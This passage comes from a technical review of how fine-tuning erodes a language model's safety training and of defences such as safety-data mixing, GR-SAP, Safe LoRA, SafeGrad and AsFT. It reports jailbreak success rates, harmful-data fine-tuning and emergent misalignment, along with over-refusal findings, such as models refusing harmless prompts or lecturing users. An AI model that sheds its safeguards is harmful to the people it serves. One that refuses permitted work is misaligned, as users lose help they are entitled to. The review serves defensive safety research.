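*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) repeated the set-up with Llama 2 7B and measured how often prompts designed to defeat refusals succeeded. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues drew their safety examples from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues released, either at random or by choosing only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm.

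| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Attack success, random choice (%) | Attack success, refusals spread over categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58 | – |
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 safety examples, about 1.2% of the training data. Careful selection helped most when there were few examples and made little difference with 500 or more. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more training data, but in the results a reduction of that size took 100 examples, or 0.5%.

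The grammatical form of the safety examples matters as well as their number. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the same requests rephrased as instructions, the models complied more often with harmful instructions.

### Refusing too much

With 2,000 safety examples, the LLaMA 7B model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Pham and colleagues, and several later studies, also found that models refuse more harmless prompts as the amount of safety data grows.

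According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless lookalikes, and this effect appears early in training. Safety training in that study raised the refusal rate for harmless lookalikes above 20%. Refusal probably spreads because the model represents the two kinds of request in similar ways.

Some of the examples also demonstrate the wrong behavior. Pham and colleagues sorted the Bianchi dataset with a classifier and found refusals of harmless requests among the supposedly good answers. One answer responds to a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robbery with a lecture on why robbery is wrong.

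Developers can limit over-refusal by balancing refusals with harmless examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal in a small Brazilian Portuguese model nearly doubled when its developers added many more refusals but no more general data, whose share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The choice of harmless examples may matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports less over-refusal with 248 harmless prompts built around the cues that trigger refusals than with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca.

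Another remedy is to change the answers in the safety examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples into a stock apology ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that follow it. They mixed different versions of these examples with 1,024 Alpaca instructions and trained four models on the mixtures. After training on the full answers, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Training on the reasons alone raised this to 71%, and training on reasons that named the requested action raised it to 80%.

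Leaving out the apology and keeping only the reasons made the models slightly less safe. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on a second test. Kim and Kim used models without earlier instruction or safety training, so an aligned model that already gives the stock apology may benefit less.

### Safety data from the model itself

The best safety examples might be the ones used to align the model, but most developers don't publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the aligned model write substitutes. They tell the model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft or self-harm, and ask it to repeat the request. They also supply the first words of the reply, so the model continues by inventing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, then remove near-duplicates, irrelevant requests and odd text.

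The model then answers the remaining requests. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, flags the unsafe answers, and the model replaces each one after being explicitly told to refuse. The process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the developer can reuse the results for other tasks.

Before any answers are replaced, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\bigl[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{D},\;y\sim\pi_0}\bigl[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\bigr], \qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{1-r},$$

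where $\hat{D}$ is the collection of invented requests, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $r$ the share of safety examples in the mix. Fang and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.11.

They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five tasks: GSM8K, MATH, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For comparison, they mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, after removing answers marked as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over four sets of test requests. The results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

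| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

GR-SAP left every model at least as safe as it was before fine-tuning. OLMo2 is the only one of these models whose original safety data have been published, and mixing in those data gave 0.6%, about the same as GR-SAP. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande and from 56.9% to 52.7% on MedQA, though its results varied widely between runs.

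Most of the gain for Llama 3 came from replacing unsafe answers with refusals rather than from replay. With the model's unedited answers, the harm rate was 5.9%, barely below the 6.3% without safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. This makes sense because training on unedited answers pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which included answering some harmful requests. OLMo2 gave few unsafe answers to begin with, and its unedited answers worked almost as well as the edited ones.

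Fang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that self-generated data can stand in for the original. If $C_s$ is the original safety data and $\hat{C}$ the model's unedited version, then

$$\text{KL}(C_s\,\|\,\hat{C}) = \text{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\bigl[\text{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\bigr],$$

where $D_s$ is the distribution of the original requests and $\mu_s$ that of the original answers. The first term measures how far the invented requests differ from the real ones, and the second how far the model falls short of the answers it was meant to learn. They consider both terms small. But the large benefit of rewriting Llama 3's answers suggests that the second is not negligible for every model.

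The harm rates may overstate how well the method works, because WildGuard both selected the answers to rewrite and judged the final models. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal. One of their examples of a model failure is Llama 3 describing a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider a reasonable request. Training a model to refuse such requests would lower its harm rate but make it less useful.

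A larger share of safety data sometimes gave worse results. On WildJailbreak, Llama 3's harm rate after GSM8K training was 0.9% with a 10% share of GR-SAP data but 8.1% with a 30% share. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise, but they didn't test this.

### When safety data make a model less safe

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found poor results with BeaverTails in *DataRx*, using only one safety example for every 100 task examples. They trained LoRA adapters on the five tasks above plus code generation and translation, and averaged harmful compliance over three tests. DataRx is their method for choosing better examples from a safety dataset.

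| Model | Task data only | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Adding about 70 to 100 random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama 3's harm rate, while adding the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. A likely reason is that many BeaverTails answers are not refusals. In one entry, the user wants to slip an insect into a friend's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to suggest how.

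An experiment by Pham and colleagues supports this explanation. They had GPT-4o mini write a refusal to each of about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, for about $0.70 in total. Models trained on samples of these refusals were safer than models trained on the same number of BeaverTails answers marked as safe. In an earlier comparison of 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests also worked better than safe but compliant answers or examples with harmless requests.

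DataRx looks for refusals that the model doesn't already give. Zhang and colleagues first record the model's internal activity on 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, and average each group to get a refusal centre $C_r$ and a compliance centre $C_c$ in every layer. The refusal score of a request and answer $d$ in one layer is

$$s(d)=\cos\bigl(h(d),C_r\bigr)-\cos\bigl(h(d),C_c\bigr),$$

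where $h(d)$ is the model's activity at the end of the answer. They average the score over all layers, then subtract the score of the model's own answer from that of the dataset's answer. The examples with the largest differences go into the training mix.

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scores 0.14 and Llama 3's own reply scores −0.10, a difference of 0.24. Llama 3 already refuses a question about robbing the Louvre, and its reply scores 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the dataset's. The Mount Rushmore example is therefore much more useful. This fits the GR-SAP result, where the most valuable examples were also those the model had got wrong.

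Part of DataRx's advantage comes from the simpler step of considering only refusals of harmful requests. With BeaverTails and Llama 3, choosing refusals evenly across categories, as Pham and colleagues recommend, lowered the harm rate from 59.2% to 27.9%. DataRx lowered it further, to 13.7%. With Aegis, the two methods were much closer, at 6.0% and 4.3%. Using DataRx to choose among GR-SAP's self-generated examples reduced Llama 3's harm rate from 12.0% to 3.4%. Even with DataRx, over-refusal generally rose as harmful compliance fell.

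Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless task data can significantly reduce a model's safety when the learning rate is high. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 greatly increased the loss of safety in all three models, but usually improved task accuracy. At the higher rate, Llama 3 complied with 14% of harmful requests after training on translation and 31% after training on GSM8K. A developer who tunes only for task accuracy would therefore tend to choose the more dangerous rate. Differences in learning rate may also explain some of the conflicting reports about GSM8K.

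### Harm that begins with an innocent question

The safety examples so far all respond to requests that a model should recognise as harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model learns behaviour that is right in one setting and repeats it in settings where that behaviour is wrong.

One of their training questions is whether a wildlife survey should filter background sound out of its recordings or preserve it. The answer, reasonably, is to preserve it. A matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get consent before preserving background sounds. Llama-3-8B originally recommended explicit consent, but after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples about research and other shareable data, it advised keeping the raw recordings because background noise can reveal when people are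 at home.

The researchers ran similar tests on two other subjects, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A language model judged whether each answer was misaligned, meaning inappropriate for its context.

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before (%) | Misaligned after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
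| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Factual accounts of risky behaviour | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

Bakman and colleagues then tried the usual remedy, adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 task examples and, in a separate test, all 2,483 from Bianchi and colleagues. Neither reliably reduced the privacy failures, even when safety examples outnumbered task examples by four to one. Results for the other two subjects were similar, with modest improvements in a few cases. Filtering the training data would not have helped either, because every answer was appropriate to its question.

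The failures were also hard to detect, because models trained on the research-data examples showed little change on three broader alignment tests. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) independently found that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's handling of private information while its scores on standard safety tests stay high. This happened in six models, with training data that included emotional conversations and code for debugging.

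The confusion seems to arise because the models already represented the training and test questions similarly before fine-tuning, so training shifted both in the same direction. When the researchers made these representations less similar during training, misalignment usually fell substantially. General refusals probably help little because the requests they answer look quite different from these questions.

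These experiments show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. Bakman and colleagues wrote each test question to mirror a training question, and all 1,000 training examples in a set pushed the same behaviour. Rewording the test questions reduced the privacy failures but didn't eliminate them. They also found a weaker version of the problem when training on real data. They picked 391 examples from Dolly that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Training on these led to more unfair choices between groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

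### Examples matched to the context at risk

The best available remedy is to add training examples from the context where the model might fail. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiment, about 50 examples of good advice on private data brought misalignment back to its original level. The gender experiment needed 25, and the physical safety experiment needed between 10 and 50. These figures are probably optimistic, because the added examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions. Showing the model a few good examples in the prompt also worked in most cases and required no further training. A general reminder that appropriate behaviour depends on context was much less effective.

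Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, medicine, in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. They scored 100,000 answers to patients' questions from a common training set and found only 28% relatively safe. Typical risks were overconfident diagnoses and harmful advice, which ordinary refusal data don't address. They combined 25,000 rewritten answers that clinicians had reviewed with other answers chosen for their similarity in effect, then weighted this safety set by $\rho$ and unscreened medical data by $1-\rho$. Compared with the best competing selection method, the share of safe responses was 4.6 points higher for a Llama model and 3.0 points higher for a Qwen model. Raising $\rho$ made the models safer but reduced their medical ability somewhat.

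Both approaches require the developer to know which context is at risk. A hospital can guess that its model may give overconfident diagnoses, but few people would expect training on wildlife recordings to affect advice about smart homes.

### A 3% share in practice

Suppose a maker of smart-home devices has 10,000 examples for training a support assistant and wants safety examples to make up 3% of the mix. If it keeps all 10,000, it needs $n$ safety examples such that

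$$\frac{n}{10{,}000+n}=0.03,$$

which gives $n \approx 309$. If it holds the total at 10,000 instead, it needs 300 safety examples and must drop 300 task examples. Either way, a batch of 128 contains about four safety examples. Short refusals may count for less than 3% of the training, because the loss often gives every token equal weight.

If the company spreads 309 clear refusals over the 38 topics in GR-SAP, each topic gets about eight. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that this could prevent much of the rise in compliance with direct requests for help with theft, violence or fraud. Protection against unfamiliar topics and wording would be less certain. The refusals would not teach the assistant to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a device, and could make it refuse them more often.

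It also would not stop the assistant from recommending that the company keep customers' recordings without consent, if the task data had taught the assistant to ask for complete logs. The company could reserve 50 of the 309 places for privacy questions and another 50 for harmless requests that sound dangerous. But Bakman and colleagues added their 50 matched examples to only 1,000 task examples. If protection depends more on the proportion of matched examples than on their number, the company would need about 500 privacy examples for the same protection, which is more than all 309 places.

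## The case for keeping updates away from safety-critical directions

Refusals in the training data affect the same weights as the task examples, and the task examples can have the larger effect. A developer could instead restrict the update so that training on the task changes the weights only in ways that don't affect refusals. This would be easiest if safety depended on a small part of the model that a developer could find and avoid. Several methods based on this idea have sharply reduced harmful compliance with little loss of task accuracy, though mostly in tests where the researchers had added harmful examples to the data. It is less clear that the methods work for the reasons their designers give.

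### Finding a safety direction

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of the idea. It identifies sparse regions of the weights whose removal made a model less safe. But freezing those regions during fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe, according to a summary in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Presumably the remaining weights could change the behaviour on their own.

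Later methods look for directions instead of individual weights. A change to the weights is a long list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow on a map. One way to estimate the direction that matters for safety is to subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

For Llama 2, this means subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's, both published by Meta. The subtraction needs no data, but the result, $V$, also contains everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to hold a conversation.

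Another way is to compute a safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ on harmful requests with safe answers and take its gradient, $g_{\text{safe}}$. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$,

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + g_{\text{safe}}\cdot\delta.$$

The dot product $g_{\text{safe}}\cdot\delta$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is zero, the change is orthogonal (at right angles) to the gradient, and the safety loss stays about the same. The gradient reflects safety more specifically than $V$ does, if the examples are good. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, so the trainer has to recompute the gradient at every step.

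### Projecting a finished adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a LoRA adapter after training has ended. For each adapted layer, they compute $V$ and from it the matrix

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They multiply the adapter's update $\Delta W$ by $C$ and measure how closely the result agrees with the original update:

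$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}.$$

If this cosine falls below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$, which keeps the part of the update that lies along the alignment directions and discards the rest. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. The theory is that safety suffers when an update departs from those directions.

Hsu and colleagues trained two chat models to summarise dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and, in some runs, 100 harmful ones. In the table, the harm rate is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that contain no refusal phrase. The task score measures word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1, in per cent).

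| Training | Llama 2 7B: harm / task | Llama 3 8B: harm / task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0 / 34.0 | 6.4 / 28.7 |
| Harmless data, plain LoRA | 9.7 / 49.6 | 7.3 / 49.0 |
| Harmless data, Safe LoRA | 3.9 / 51.0 | 7.0 / 47.6 |
| With harmful data, plain LoRA | 45.5 / 50.7 | 20.6 / 49.4 |
| With harmful data, safety examples added | 10.3 / 50.2 | 8.5 / 48.9 |
| With harmful data, Safe LoRA | 8.8 / 49.8 | 10.3 / 49.0 |

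Safe LoRA and mixing in just ten safety examples each removed most of the harm. The gap between the two methods was much wider when the researchers trained Llama 2 on about 50,000 Alpaca instructions. The harm rate rose to 86.7% with plain LoRA, 80% with ten safety examples mixed in, and only 6.7% with Safe LoRA. But ten examples were far too small a share of that dataset to test data mixing fairly.

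Although the matrix $C$ is called a projection, it multiplies each direction by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $V$. A true projection would keep some directions in full and delete the others. For a square matrix, $C$'s scaling factors average to the root-mean-square change that alignment made to a single weight, which is usually far below 1. "Projecting" a layer may therefore nearly delete its update.

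One of the experiments fits this explanation. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful examples alone and then applied $C$ to every adapted layer. The harm rate was 3.03%, the same as before fine-tuning, and the score for conversation quality was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before. In the summary task, Safe LoRA changed only seven layers, about 11% of the total, so most of what the model had learned survived. Deleting the update in the same seven layers would show whether the direction matters at all.

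The exact estimate of $V$ doesn't seem to matter much either. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which proposes a related method, applied Safe LoRA to Qwen-2 with two versions of the safety subspace, one built with the base model and the other with a model trained on 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. Most of the projected updates were the same.

### Projecting each gradient

Gradient surgery intervenes during training instead of afterwards. In SafeGrad, the method of Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, the trainer computes two gradients at each step, $g_{\text{task}}$ from the task data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from a small set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task makes safety worse. The trainer then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient,

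$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}},$$

and updates the weights with $g'_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ is usually 1. If the gradients don't conflict, the task gradient stays as it is.

Take a model with two weights, a task gradient of $(-3, 4)$ and a safety gradient of $(1, 0)$. Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. The projection gives

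$$(-3,4) - \frac{-3}{1}\,(1,0) = (0,4).$$

The length of the task part of the update falls by 20%, from 5 to 4, and to a first approximation this part no longer affects the safety loss. Adding the safety gradient gives $(1, 4)$, which improves both the task loss and the safety loss.

Real conflicts are much milder than the cosine of −0.6 in the example above. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when all the task data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were harmful. Projection preserves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$ of the gradient's length, so even a cosine of −0.16 shortens it by only about 1.3%. This helps explain why the task scores barely drop.

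The main test used 1,000 examples of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The table shows harm rate and task accuracy as percentages, averaged over five shares of harmful data. Both defences had 100 safety examples.

| Model | Plain SFT: harm / task | Safety-data mixing: harm / task | SafeGrad: harm / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.4 / 94.3 | 22.8 / 94.2 | 4.0 / 93.7 |
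| Llama 3 8B | 53.1 / 94.7 | 31.6 / 94.3 | 2.9 / 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5 / 95.3 | 30.3 / 95.1 | 5.8 / 95.0 |

The averages don't show how much the results depend on the share of harmful data. At 5%, safety-data mixing did as well as SafeGrad on the Gemma model, with a harm rate of 3.1% against 3.3%. At 25%, the harm rate rose to 37.5% with mixing but only to 4.2% with SafeGrad.

SafeGrad differs from mixing in more than projection. Its safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and current models' answers to safety prompts, rather than the usual SFT loss. With 20% harmful data, the harm rate was 32.7% with mixing, 11.7% for SafeGrad with an SFT loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. SafeGrad also gives the safety examples their own gradient at every step, whereas they made up only about 9% of the data in the mixture. Some of the fall from 32.7% to 11.7% may come from this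 extra weight.

Projection may add little for a developer with harmless data. The average cosine is 0.02, so there is usually no conflict to remove, and most of the protection would have to come from the KL loss. SafeGrad would then amount to replay of safety prompts with a KL penalty.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and resolves them by choosing at random which of the two gradients to correct, so as not to favour either objective. In the example above, correcting the safety gradient instead would change it from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, 0.48)$. Adding the unchanged task gradient gives $(-2.36, 4.48)$, and the step would still make safety worse. Choosing at random can therefore harm safety in a single step, though the choices may balance out over many.

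*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats fine-tuning as constrained optimisation, in which the model must improve on the task while its behaviour on harmful prompts stays the same. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies projection to the reverse problem, protecting a model's general abilities during safety training.

### Penalising movement in the weights

A penalty discourages unwanted movement without forbidding it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same difference $V$ as Safe LoRA and split each update into a part along it and a part orthogonal to it. Training then lowers the loss

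$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2,$$

where $C_\perp$ picks out the orthogonal part and $\lambda$ is normally 1. The adapter can move freely along the alignment direction but pays for moving in any other.

Yang and colleagues trained four models to sort news articles by topic on 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. The table again gives harm rate and task accuracy as percentages.

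| Model | Plain SFT: harm / task | Safety-data mixing: harm / task | Safe LoRA: harm / task | AsFT: harm / task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.6 / 84.3 | 16.8 / 84.4 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6 / 90.3 | 18.8 / 89.0 | 26.4 / 87.8 | 15.2 / 92.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.2 / 90.3 | 7.2 / 83.3 | 8.4 / 85.5 | 5.2 / 87.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0 / 88.3 | 7.6 / 84.7 | 8.4 / 84.7 | 6.0 / 86.6 |

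AsFT had the lowest harm rate in every model, and it matched or beat safety-data mixing on accuracy in all but one, where it was 0.1 points behind. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates. When the news data contained nothing harmful, however, there was little harm to reduce. Llama 2's harm rate was 2.4% after plain SFT and 1.6% with either AsFT or safety-data mixing.

The researchers explain these results with a "narrow safety basin". They moved each model's weights in different directions and measured how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe. Three models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along $V$ as along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. Harmful updates were also almost exactly orthogonal to $V$, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

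This explanation has three weaknesses. First, being orthogonal to $V$ doesn't make a change harmful. Random directions were also nearly orthogonal to $V$, with a cosine of 0.0085, and earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite found that models stay safe under moderate random changes. Second, if $V$ is a single direction among billions, penalising everything orthogonal to it penalises almost the whole update, which would limit damage of any kind. Third, Yang and colleagues showed that penalising movement along $V$ instead leaves the harm rate high, but that would also happen if updates hardly moved along $V$ anyway. A uniform penalty on the whole update, like the one Sliwa and colleagues used to test LaLoRA, would be a better check.

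The penalty also doesn't depend on which way the model moves along $V$. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one, but the penalty would be zero.

AsFT can work without the unaligned model. Instead, the developer fine-tunes on harmful data to find a harmful direction, then steers training away from it. Across five training set sizes, this version reduced Llama 2's harm rate from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the standard version reduced it to 3.2%.

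### Protecting the first words of an answer

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a weight change predicts forgetting poorly, which is a reason to constrain the model's answers rather than its weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the first few tokens of an answer matter most. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 42% of harmful requests when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, compared with about 1.5% without them. After six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model complied with 87.9% of harmful requests, and its token probabilities had changed most at the start of the answer.

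Their remedy replaces the SFT loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_0$ is the aligned starting model. This has the same effect as ordinary SFT with each token's gradient multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+R_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $R_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one. At the start, $R_t$ is 1 and so is the weight. As a token becomes more likely than it was, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster.

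Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Training therefore soon stops changing the start of an answer but keeps changing the rest almost as usual.

These experiments included several harmless datasets, unlike most of the tests of Safe LoRA, SafeGrad and AsFT. Before fine-tuning, the harm rate was 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

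| Training data | Llama 2, plain SFT: harm / task | Llama 2, constrained: harm / task | Gemma, plain SFT: harm / task | Gemma, constrained: harm / task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 / 51.7 | 3.2 / 50.1 | 2.0 / 51.5 | 2.4 / 51.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 99.1 | 3.2 / 98.5 | 2.8 / 99.2 | 2.4 / 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 / 41.7 | 2.0 / 37.4 | 2.9 / 63.3 | 1.7 / 63.6 |

In the two cases where plain SFT did a lot of damage, the constraint prevented nearly all of it. It reduced task performance most on GSM8K for Llama 2, by 4.3 points, and plain SFT had done little harm there. The constraint was compared only with plain SFT, so the results don't show whether a few hundred safety examples would have worked as well. The method is also unlikely to help when the question is innocent but the answer is harmful. Bad advice about privacy, for instance, may start with the same words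 as good advice.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for important tokens by identity instead of position. It compares the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model assign to tokens on harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. It then constrains the model's confidence in these tokens during fine-tuning.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

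A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. If safety had its own subspace, a developer could protect it without giving up anything needed for the task. Ponkshe and colleagues reject this idea. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) appears to support it, but the two groups compared different things.

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | Mou and colleagues |
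|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights | Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights |
| Main comparison | Alignment updates with later updates from mathematics or harmful data | Safety updates with the weights the model had before |
| Finding | Directions that matter for safety also matter for other learning | LoRA safety updates largely avoid the original weights' strongest directions |
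| Conclusion | Safety can't be cleanly separated from useful learning | LoRA can add safety with little interference |

Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest singular vectors of $V$ as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. In Llama-2-7B, keeping the strongest half of the alignment directions gave 26% accuracy on GSM8K and a harmfulness score of 2.61 out of 5, compared with 25% and 2.09 for a random half. In this model, the alignment directions thus contributed slightly more to mathematical accuracy and considerably more to harmfulness than the random half did. This is evidence against the assumption in Safe LoRA and AsFT that movement along these directions is safe.

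The researchers also tried the reverse, removing the alignment directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical ability fell more than when they removed random directions. No single layer separated the two any better. The strongest directions of the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more than those of any other pair. If safety had a separate subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have overlapped most.

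Their claim about the model's internal activity is weaker. They found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces, but the two kinds of prompt can still occupy different parts of a shared subspace. Cao and colleagues' probe, for example, could still distinguish them after fine-tuning.

Mou and colleagues aimed to make chat models safer rather than protect them during later training. They trained each model on 4,000 attempts to get round its refusals, paired with safe answers. LoRA cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered the model's MMLU score only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the attack success rate to 0.05% but lowered the MMLU score to 9.3%. Fully fine-tuned models also often refused harmless questions.

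To explain the difference, the researchers compared the eight strongest input directions of each safety update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The highest similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more in most layers, but it disturbed the model's internal activity less on ordinary prompts. LoRA adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general ability, so LoRA alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

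However, low similarity does not guarantee that an update is harmless. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting also have little similarity to the original singular vectors. In addition, eight directions are a small part of a matrix that has thousands of them.

The two sets of measurements can both be right, because a safety update may avoid the strongest directions of the original weights and still overlap with the directions that later training on mathematics changes. Ponkshe and colleagues also mostly examined safety that developers had trained into the models along with general helpfulness, while Mou and colleagues added safety separately through LoRA. A direct test would be to add safety through LoRA, fine-tune the model on a new task and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

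The dispute matters less for gradient surgery. SafeGrad only needs a gradient that shows which small changes would damage safety at the current step, not a permanent safety subspace. If safety and the task depend on the same directions, the method can still remove conflicts as they arise, though it would remove more of the task gradient when a conflict is serious.

A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), suggests that a direction can be geometrically distinct without being a useful target. It studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. The researchers took a direction associated with misalignment and removed its overlap with a related subspace. About 99% of the direction remained in each of three layers, but removing the direction from the model did not selectively protect it against misalignment.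 The test used only 75 distinct prompts in one set and 24 items in the other, so it could have missed a modest protective effect.

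## Which methods forget less when they learn equally well

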